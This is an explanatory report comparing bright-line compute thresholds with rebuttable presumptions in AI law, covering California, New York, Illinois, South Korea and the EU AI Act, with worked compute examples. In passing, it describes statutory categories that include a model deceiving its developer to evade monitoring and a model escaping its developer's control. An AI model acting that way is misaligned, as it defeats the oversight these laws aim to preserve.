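# Rebuttable presumptions and bright-line thresholds in AI regulation

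## What is the choice between a fixed line and a rebuttable presumption?

Several governments place extra safety duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. The condition that determines which models these duties cover is the law's trigger. Many AI triggers use training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. Some lawmakers set a fixed line, or bright-line threshold, so that the duties cover every model above a certain amount of compute and none below it, and nobody may contest an individual case. Others use a rebuttable presumption, under which the authorities treat a model above that amount as needing oversight unless its developer shows otherwise.

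Take a language model with 100 billion active parameters, which its developer trained on 20 trillion tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the active ones are those that take part in processing any given piece of text (some designs leave most of the model idle at each step). Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

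6 × (100 × 10^9 parameters) × (20 × 10^12 tokens) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The presumption in the EU AI Act starts at 10^25, so this model falls just above it. The fixed lines in US state laws are higher. The line in Illinois SB 315 is 10^26, more than eight times what this developer used. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that criticises both numbers, notes that the EU also lets a developer argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which a fixed line does not allow.

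### Counting the operations

The unit in these laws is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with it, is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, together they perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and need about 35 days to train the model above.

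The six in the formula is the number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. The computer first multiplies a signal by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The formula is an approximation and leaves out some of the work of handling long texts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes both this parameter-based method and a hardware-based one, which calculates compute from the chips and their running time, as in the 35-day example.

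*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports no agreed standard for what to include in the count, though the arithmetic is more settled. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from broad data. The EU figure is cumulative and also includes fine-tuning (later, more specialised training) and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and synthetic data is below 10^25 by the usual count but above it by the EU's.

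Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it afterwards. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk. Either proxy can be wrong, and a fixed line and a rebuttable presumption differ mainly in what anyone can do when that happens.

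### Five kinds of trigger

The options run from the most mechanical to the most discretionary:

| Trigger | Who decides | When | Who must produce evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed line | The legislature, or an agency with power to set the number | Before training | The developer, but only about the number |
| Conclusive presumption | The legislature | Before training | Whoever must establish the number; evidence against the conclusion is irrelevant |
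| Rebuttable presumption | The legislature for the ordinary case, a regulator or court for the exception | Before training, then again if the developer objects | The developer, on why its model is an exception |
| Multi-factor standard | A regulator or court that weighs several features | Mostly after training | Usually the side that wants the duties to apply |
| Designation | A regulator, for one model or company | Whenever the regulator acts | The regulator, which must justify its decision |

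President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, contained a pure fixed line. Until the Department of Commerce wrote a fuller definition, reporting duties applied to general-purpose models above 10^26 FLOP and to models above 10^23 FLOP trained mainly on biological sequence data. The developer of the example model would have had no reporting duties under the general line, however alarming the model's test results.

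A conclusive presumption is worded like a rule about evidence, but no contrary evidence can rebut it. *Key Points*, a chapter in an American textbook on evidence, classifies such presumptions as substantive rules of law. A legislature that "conclusively presumed" every model above 10^25 FLOP to be dangerous would be setting a fixed line and giving its reason.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but the developer can try to rebut this presumption. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* favours a similar approach, which uses compute as a filter to identify models for further scrutiny and includes a way to update the threshold.

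Executive Order 14110 also contained a multi-factor standard. Its broader definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. The example model is large enough, but its developer could learn whether it meets the rest of the definition only by testing the finished model. A standard of this kind is therefore a poor tool for regulating training itself.

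Designation does not require a numerical threshold. Under the EU Act, the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It considers seven criteria, including the size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The EU therefore combines a presumption with a standard and a power to designate, and the full duties may still apply to a model below 10^25 FLOP.

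### Producing evidence and persuading

A presumption shifts a burden of proof, a phrase lawyers long used for two separate duties. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) depended on this distinction. Michael Santoro injured his back and neck at work. He was diagnosed with nerve cancer within months and died of it soon after. His widow claimed benefits, arguing that the injury had caused his death. The judge who first heard the claim found the two sides' evidence equally strong and awarded her benefits under a Department of Labor rule that ties went to the claimant. The Supreme Court held that the rule was unlawful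 because federal law left the burden of persuasion with the person seeking benefits, so she lost on the same evidence.

A law that calls a presumption "rebuttable" may not say whether it shifts the burden of persuasion or only the duty to produce evidence. Congress faced this choice in the 1970s when it wrote Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs presumptions in American civil cases. The Supreme Court's draft shifted the burden of persuasion, and the House Judiciary Committee objected that this gave presumptions "too great a force". The committee also thought the rival "bursting bubble" theory, under which a presumption vanishes once the other side offers contradicting evidence, gave them "too slight an effect". As a compromise, it proposed that juries weigh the presumption itself as evidence. The Senate committee rejected this as confusing and noted that California had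 repealed a similar rule after 93 troublesome years. In the version Congress passed, a presumption shifts only the duty to produce evidence.

*Rule 301* does not bind a European regulator, or an agency with its own statute, but both face the same choice between shifting the burden of production and shifting the burden of persuasion. Suppose the developer of the example model submits benchmark results that put it well behind the leaders, the regulator's own tests show the opposite, and the evidence is evenly balanced. If the presumption shifted only the burden of production, the developer met that burden by submitting its results, and the regulator loses. If it shifted the burden of persuasion, the duties attached to the model still apply.

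The advisory committee that drafted *Rule 301* gave fairness, policy and probability as the grounds for presumptions, and these grounds can justify making the developer rebut one. Probability here means that most models above the threshold should have the capabilities that worry lawmakers. Fairness supports the requirement because the developer holds the training records and test results. EU judges reasoned the same way about corporate groups in a competition judgment reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, observing that the relevant evidence generally lies with the companies that want to rebut the presumption.

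### Rules, standards and the cost of each

Legal theorists have studied a more general version of this choice, between rules and standards, for decades. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts and regulators decide what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A rule takes more effort to write, because lawmakers must work out the right answer in advance, but less to apply, because drivers, police and judges don't have to work it out each time. Rules therefore save effort overall when the same situation comes up often.

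Judged only by how often cases arise, a standard would suit AI well while only a handful of models are in question, but that number may grow. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Investigating 200 models separately would be a lot of work for any regulator. Developers also need to know their duties before they commit money to a training run, which favours a rule even when there are few cases.

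It is less clear that lawmakers have done the work needed to write a good rule. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for either 10^25 or 10^26, and notes that no model on the market had crossed the higher figure when the Biden administration adopted it. A round number is easy to enact, but skipping the work leads to errors later. Kaplow also separates timing from complexity. Rules can be elaborate and standards crude, so writing a rule in advance does not mean it must sort cases badly.

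One way around the dilemma that Sunstein (1995) considers in *Problems with Rules* is to let officials and citizens soften the hard edges of a rule. A rebuttable presumption does this in an orderly way. The threshold decides ordinary cases, and a full inquiry is needed only when a developer contests the result. How much effort this saves depends on how many developers object and how hard each objection is to judge.

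### How triggers fail

The usual worry is that rebuttable presumptions become meaningless and fixed lines become rigid. A trigger is meaningless if covered parties can escape it so easily that its duties rarely bind. It is rigid if it keeps covering the wrong models or missing the right ones because it cannot adjust to individual cases or new technology.

If a developer could rebut a presumption with a short letter asserting that its model is unremarkable, every developer would send one. The EU judges in the Lexploria judgment saw the same danger in competition law, where accepting unsupported assertions would have left the presumption "largely robbed of its usefulness". A fixed line catches some harmless models, such as one trained with more compute than it needed, and misses some dangerous ones. It tends to miss more dangerous models as training methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds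 for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months.

But a fixed line can become meaningless too. The example model crosses 10^25 FLOP at about 16.7 trillion tokens. If its developer had stopped at 16 trillion, the total would have been 9.6 × 10^24, and a law with only a fixed line at 10^25 would not have covered the model, even though it would probably have been almost as capable. A line can also lose its meaning gradually, as could have happened with California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Its final text applied only to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that computing gets cheaper over time, so models well above the compute line could eventually have fallen below the cost line and outside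 the law without their developers doing anything to avoid it.

Presumptions, meanwhile, can become rigid. If nobody ever manages to rebut one, it works as a conclusive presumption, whatever the statute calls it. The standard example comes from EU competition law. If a parent company owns all of a subsidiary, the European Commission presumes that the parent exercises decisive influence over it, and can fine the parent for the subsidiary's part in a cartel. A 2018 dissertation on this rule is titled *The Akzo presumption; rebuttable in theory, but conclusive in practice?* Ysewyn (2018), in *Parental liability in EU cartel enforcement*, reported that no parent with a 100% stake had yet rebutted the presumption. The law firm Shearman & Sterling writes of "very few" successes, though it describes a wider presumption that had spread to stakes just short of 100% and to some joint ventures.

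Competition Bulletin (2013) reports that the EU's Court of Justice, ruling against the energy company Eni, held that a presumption can be hard to rebut without being irrebuttable. A competition-policy note on the OECD's website goes further and argues that a presumption which parties rarely rebut "is working precisely as intended".

That argument holds only if the presumed fact is nearly always true. It may well be for wholly owned subsidiaries, since a company that owns all of another can normally control it. A count of successful rebuttals cannot show whether the presumption is accurate, because few would succeed either if it were almost always right or if officials refused to accept rebuttals. The failed attempts would be more informative, especially if they showed whether a parent that really had left its subsidiary alone could have proved it, and with what documents.

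Training compute predicts capability less reliably than ownership predicts control, and Erben and colleagues report that the link has weakened as developers rely more on techniques outside pre-training. A compute presumption should therefore be wrong in more cases over time. If lawmakers kept the threshold unchanged and no developer rebutted the presumption, the likelier explanations would be that officials were asking for too much proof or that developers found it cheaper to comply than to argue.

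## Which AI laws draw a fixed line, and what follows from crossing it?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP that a developer cannot rebut. Of the three, only California's SB 53 is in force as of December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. South Korea uses the same number, but as one of three conditions, so a developer there has more grounds to dispute whether the law applies.

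The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes as the first working example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. Maldonado's critique of these thresholds for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that the first model to pass 10^26 was Grok 3, released a month later. The order's general threshold therefore never covered a model on the market, but state legislators adopted the figure anyway.

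### What counts towards the line

The three state laws define a frontier model in almost the same words. SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any foundation model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Integer operations count too, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

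The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A model can therefore cross the line after its release. If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, releases it and then uses another 8 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.03 × 10^26 and the updated model is a frontier model. The definition does not mention generating synthetic data, which the EU counts, so a developer close to the line could argue that this computation falls outside the total.

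The rules are less clear for a company that builds on somebody else's model. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. The result is arguably a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the line. The startup has used only a thousandth of that amount, so it appears to have no duties under either law. Illinois shortened the definition to someone who trains, or starts training, a frontier model with the specified computing power. That probably means the same thing, but it leaves more room to argue that the original developer's compute counts toward the startup's total.

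The words "intends to use" are also useful in practice, because a company that plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP knows from the first day that it will be a frontier developer.

New York adopted California's definition only in March 2026, when Governor Hochul signed amendments aligning the RAISE Act with SB 53. She had signed the original act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As Maldonado notes, the original act had also required a compute cost of at least $100 million and had covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from the outputs of a larger one. The amendments removed both provisions. Without the cost test, the act avoids the gradual erosion that threatened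 California's SB 1047. But without the distillation rule, a company can train a small model to imitate a frontier model and stay far below 10^26, even if the copy keeps much of the original's ability.

### Two tiers of duties

All three laws distinguish large frontier developers from other frontier developers. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a technology giant counts as large.

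California's legislators raised this revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million during drafting to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. The threshold is now harder to update because changing the definition takes a new statute.

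The New York column below is based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois column on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | South Korea AI Basic Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus two other conditions |
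| What counts | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Same | Same | Under a draft notice, all training-related computation, including data preparation and fine-tuning |
| Line for large developers | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same | None for the safety duties |
| Duties of every covered developer | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days; no false statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no false statements | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no false statements; whistleblower protection | Risk management over the model's whole life; incident reports within 24 hours; documents to the ministry |
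| Further duties of large developers | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; quarterly summaries on internal use; anonymous reporting channel for staff | Framework and both kinds of summary; disclosure statement every two years; a share of the regulator's costs | California's further duties; yearly disclosure statement; a share of the regulator's costs; yearly independent audit | None |
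| Main penalties | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | Same as New York | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Start | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | In force since 22 January 2026; fines mostly deferred for at least a year |

A developer below the revenue threshold must state in its transparency report the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1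 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The main extra duty for large developers is the safety framework, in which a company describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it secures the model's parameters against theft and how it handles incidents. The company writes the framework itself, but failing to follow it is a violation. These laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. The framework has to address those models, and the quarterly summaries are about the risks of that use.

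Reportable incidents include injuries or deaths that result from a loss of control or from theft of a model's parameters. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is also reportable, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

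Illinois is the strictest of the three because of its audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference from the other two laws. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer has to publish a redacted copy of the report. A company that first passes $500 million in revenue during 2028 would become large on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would begin 90 days later. (The firm also lists an anonymous channel for employees, with monthly updates, as something Illinois added to California's approach, but SB 53 has the same requirement.)

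LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House voted 110 to 0. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

In all three states, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A company with $40 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP and publishes no transparency report has broken the law, but that clause provides no fine for it. Employees in California can still sue over retaliation. Otherwise, crossing 10^26 FLOP has little effect on enforcement unless the company also has more than $500 million in revenue. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require further legislation.

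The penalties are also small for the companies that do face them. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and a $3 million fine at most 0.6%. Bad publicity may worry these companies more, since the laws mostly require them to publish information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency requirements also make a crude line easier to accept, because a company that is wrongly covered has to write and publish documents but can still release its model.

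The duties that follow from crossing the line could increase even if the line stays where it is. The amended RAISE Act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider additional reporting and publication requirements by regulation. If the office adds them, a wrongly covered developer will lose more from having no way to object.

### South Korea's three conditions

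South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The safety duties apply only to AI that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP in total, uses state-of-the-art technology, and risks a broad and serious impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Under the classification used earlier, this test is a multi-factor standard with a numerical entry requirement.

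Below 10^26, the safety duties do not apply, just as under a fixed line. Above it, a Korean developer can accept the compute figure and still argue that its model is well behind the leaders, or that the model's uses are too narrow to have a broad impact. Those arguments would not help a developer in California. Because the Korean duties cover only state-of-the-art models, older models should also become exempt as the technology advances, without any amendment to the compute threshold.

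These arguments concern the definition itself, although they resemble a rebuttal, and this could affect who bears the burden of proof. An authority enforcing the duties would ordinarily have to prove that all three conditions are met, rather than leave the developer to prove an exception. In practice, the developer first judges whether its AI meets the criteria. It must send its safety documents to the science ministry within three months of that determination, according to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The ministry can then request data, inspect the company and issue corrective orders.

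Korean law requires a covered developer to run a risk management programme and update its risk assessments every quarter. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams carries out the assessments. These rules are more prescriptive than SB 53, which lets the company design its own framework, but the Korean fines are much smaller.

How to count training computation is less settled in Korea than in the American states. A draft ministry notice on the safety duties counts all training-related computation, but lets a developer exclude computation that did not materially contribute to the model's actual performance. In its August comments on the draft, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), the software industry's trade association, BSA, objects that the notice does not define a material contribution. A developer at 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP might claim that 10^25 of its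 total came from failed experiments, which would reduce its count to 9.5 × 10^25. If the ministry readily accepted such claims, developers could avoid the threshold almost as easily as they could rebut a weak presumption.

Under the draft Korean rules, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model takes on the full set of safety duties if its changes are substantial and bring the model within the law. The original developer would have no duties, because its model was below the line on its own. BSA points out that the company making the changes may know nothing about the original training data, design or test results, yet would have to assess risks over the model's entire life. BSA proposes limiting that company's duties to the risks its own changes create, which seems reasonable, since it can't document another company's undisclosed training decisions.

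The government revised the decree in July 2026 to deal with matters such as public procurement and support for startups, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), and BSA still gave the threshold as 10^26 in late August. That figure may change, because a study group that the ministry set up in March is reviewing the whole Act. BSA, a member of the group, expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion.

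### Contesting coverage just above the line

Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue trains a model with 300 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (300 × 10^9) × (56 × 10^12) = 1.008 × 10^26 operations,

which is less than 1% above the line. The company's tests show that the model is far weaker than the best ones available. In California, New York and Illinois, those test results have no bearing on whether the law covers it.

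The company can still dispute the facts that put it above the line. The rule of thumb is too rough to settle a 1% margin, so chip records might show a total below 10^26. Experts and officials may also disagree about which models have crossed the line. Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model in the world met Korea's standard, seven months after the release of Grok 3, which Maldonado counts as above 10^26. The company could also argue that a firm whose revenue puts the group over $500 million is not an affiliate, or that its model is too specialised to be a foundation model.

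California's SB 53 has no procedure for a developer to contest coverage in advance. The Attorney General recovers penalties by suing, so a developer that believes the law does not cover it can either comply anyway or wait and defend itself in court. There, the Attorney General would ordinarily have to prove that the developer was above both thresholds. The statute does shift the burden of proof for retaliation claims. Once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. The legislators wrote no similar rule for coverage, so they probably meant the compute threshold to be final.

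New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited New York universities to the extent that they are doing academic research. A large developer also gets notice and a hearing before the regulator can fine it $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, and it could presumably use that hearing to argue that its revenue or compute is too low for the act to apply. The act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm, but that argument would not exempt the developer from the act.

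Illinois offers the same kind of hearing over disclosure statements, and its Attorney General also has to sue to recover the larger penalties. The act has no exemption for harmless models. In all three states, a developer just above the line can dispute the measurement but cannot avoid the law by showing that its model is harmless. The company in this example could use its test results only in Korea, where it could argue that they show the model is not state of the art.

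### Federal proposals

The main federal proposal with a similar line is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. Maldonado reports that its definition uses the same 10^26 line as the states. It was still a draft when she wrote, after Illinois had enacted its law, so it imposed no duties.

OpenAI published its own blueprint at about the same time. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint proposes writing SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law and then barring states from regulating separately. Because the three laws share a definition, Congress could do this without choosing between different thresholds. Choosing which duties to impose would be harder, since only SB 315, the Illinois law, requires outside audits.

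*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. It also notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

California and New York may let a developer satisfy state incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois lets a developer satisfy its whole act this way, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. In each case, the state law still covers the developer, who chooses only which set of requirements to follow.

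A federal line could also be lower. David Sacks, the investor whom President Trump appointed as his AI adviser, has objected that a line at 10^25 FLOP would eventually cover startups. Rough arithmetic supports his objection. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the earlier example of a 35-day run on 10,000 chips (1.2 × 10^25 FLOP) costs about $17 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. At the same price, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so the higher line excludes most startups for now, but falling prices and better chips will gradually weaken that protection too.

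One reply is that a revenue test protects startups better than a higher compute line does. Under the state laws, a startup above the compute line mostly has to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents. A federal law with a 10^25 line and the same revenue test would cover more companies but require little of the small ones. This would address the complaint about burden, but it would also exempt a startup with a dangerous model from the most important duties. Congress would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

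### Lines that would ban training

Some proposals for an international treaty would ban training any model above a set amount of compute. The proposed ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The $17 million model would use twelve times the lowest ceiling, while the highest would allow ten times as much compute as the thresholds in American state laws. A false positive would harm developers far more under such a treaty than under SB 53, because they would lose the model and not just the time it takes to write a report. That strengthens the case for allowing exceptions, but it would be hard to prove that a model deserved one, because the best evidence of what a model can do comes from testing it, and a banned model could not be trained and tested.

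## How does the EU AI Act presume systemic risk, and how can a developer rebut it?

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer whose model is just above the compute threshold can argue that the model is too weak to need the extra duties. California, New York and Illinois do not allow this argument. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that has applied since 27 July 2026, mainly postponed and simplified the rules on high-risk AI systems, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The consolidated text of the Act marks no changes to Articles 51 and 52.

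A developer whose rebuttal fails must test its model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and hacking. These duties apply even if the model is published under an open-source licence. A developer that breaches them can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

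### The presumption and the notification

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

In principle, benchmarks could also show that a model has such capabilities. But the Commission must first specify the tests in a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that it can adopt without reopening the statute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that, until then, a developer must notify the Commission only if its model passes 10^25 FLOP or if it heavily modifies somebody else's systemic-risk model.

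A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the compute threshold, or of it becoming known that it will. Because companies reserve chips long before they use them, the Commission expects a developer to estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run starts. A developer whose estimate is above the threshold therefore has to notify the Commission before training begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking its compute for as long as the model exists, because later fine-tuning counts towards the same total.

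The notification can be short. The developer gives its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how it calculated it, including any approximations.

A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is large. The Commission sets an indicative threshold of one third of the original training compute, which the modification must exceed. For the earlier example model, trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company can neither find nor estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. If a modification to a systemic-risk model exceeds the threshold, the modified model is also presumed to pose systemic risk, and the company must notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large.

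### What the developer has to show

A developer that wants to contest the classification attaches its arguments to the notification. *Article 52*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, as well as that the model has them but poses no systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to those capabilities, so disproving the capabilities also disproves the risks. Read literally, the rebuttal provision might allow only the second argument, because it covers models that already meet the capability condition. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means, but the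 Commission's reading is probably right. If a developer could not contest the capabilities, there would be little reason for Article 51 to call them presumed.

The Commission asks for evidence of the model's current or expected capabilities. This evidence can include forecasts, because notification may come before training. A developer can train several small models, plot their benchmark scores against the compute used to train them, and extend the curve to the compute planned for the full model. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the number of parameters, the training data and techniques, the tools the model will use and how much text it can handle at once.

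A developer cannot rebut the presumption by showing that its model, though as capable as the leading models, refuses to discuss weapons or has a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. Safeguards count only towards meeting these duties. This makes sense, because users sometimes get around safeguards, and a developer exempt from the duties would no longer have to check whether its safeguards worked.

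That leaves little room to argue instead that a model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk. The guidelines give no example of such a model. A developer might point out that only a few customers will ever have access, but the Commission could treat restricted access as another mitigation.

The developer bears both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion, so it would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. The guidelines give it the "burden of adducing evidence", which on its own could mean only the burden of production, and any serious set of benchmark results would meet that. The burden of persuasion follows from two other rules taken together. The Commission will ask whether the developer's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, a phrase that also appears in the EU's Digital Markets Act. Under Article 52, the Commission must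 also reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated where the developer "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk.

### The decision and when duties apply

Before the Commission rejects a developer's arguments, it must send the developer a draft decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. A developer could presumably challenge a rejection in the EU courts. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide.

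Filing arguments against the presumption does not suspend the developer's duties. The duties begin when the model meets the capability condition, which in practice means when its training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations, and they continue until the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the arguments. The developer must therefore comply however long the Commission takes to decide, and can't delay the duties by submitting a weak case.

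After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the developer must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the developer learns that the information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then change its acceptance to a rejection, or keep the acceptance in place and designate the model on other grounds.

| What happens | When the systemic-risk duties apply |
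| --- | --- |
| The Commission rejects the arguments | From the moment the model meets the capability condition |
| The Commission accepts the arguments | Until it informs the developer of its decision |
| The Commission designates a model whose developer failed to notify | From the moment the model met the capability condition, with a possible fine for the silence |
| The Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | From the moment it informs the developer |

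### One model with weak scores and with strong ones

Suppose the developer of the example model settles its plan on 1 February and starts the 35-day training run on 1 March. It knows on 1 February that the total will be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it has to notify by 15 February, before there is a model to test.

In the first version, the developer uses small trial models to forecast that the finished model will score about 55% on a set of reasoning and coding tests on which the leading models score 85%. It sends the Commission the forecast, its forecasting method and a description of the model's data and training techniques. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. This model exceeds it by only 20%, and Grok 3 had used more than eight times as much compute as this model by February 2025. These facts support the developer, and the Commission would have good reason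 to accept its rebuttal.

At 3.456 × 10^23 FLOP a day, the training run passes 10^25 FLOP on its 29th day, 29 March. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments before then, the systemic-risk duties never begin. If it accepts them on 15 May, the duties will have applied for almost seven weeks, and the developer can then drop them.

The developer might later use reinforcement learning to raise the score from 55% to 80%. That would be a substantial change, because the Commission had accepted the rebuttal mainly on the basis of the forecast. The developer would have to notify the Commission again, and its second rebuttal might well fail.

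If the developer found better data, the same compute could produce a much better model, with a benchmark forecast of 84%. The developer could still point out that the model barely exceeds the compute threshold, but its own forecast would undermine the argument. It also couldn't rely on its safeguards. The Commission would send a draft rejection, hear the developer's response and confirm the classification. The duties would apply from 29 March, however long the exchange took.

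A model with uneven abilities is harder to classify. It might score 55% on most tests but match the leading models at finding security flaws in software. Neither the definition of high-impact capabilities nor the guidelines specify whether a model has to match the leaders in general or only in one dangerous field. Given how strong the developer's case must be, the developer would probably fail to rebut the presumption.

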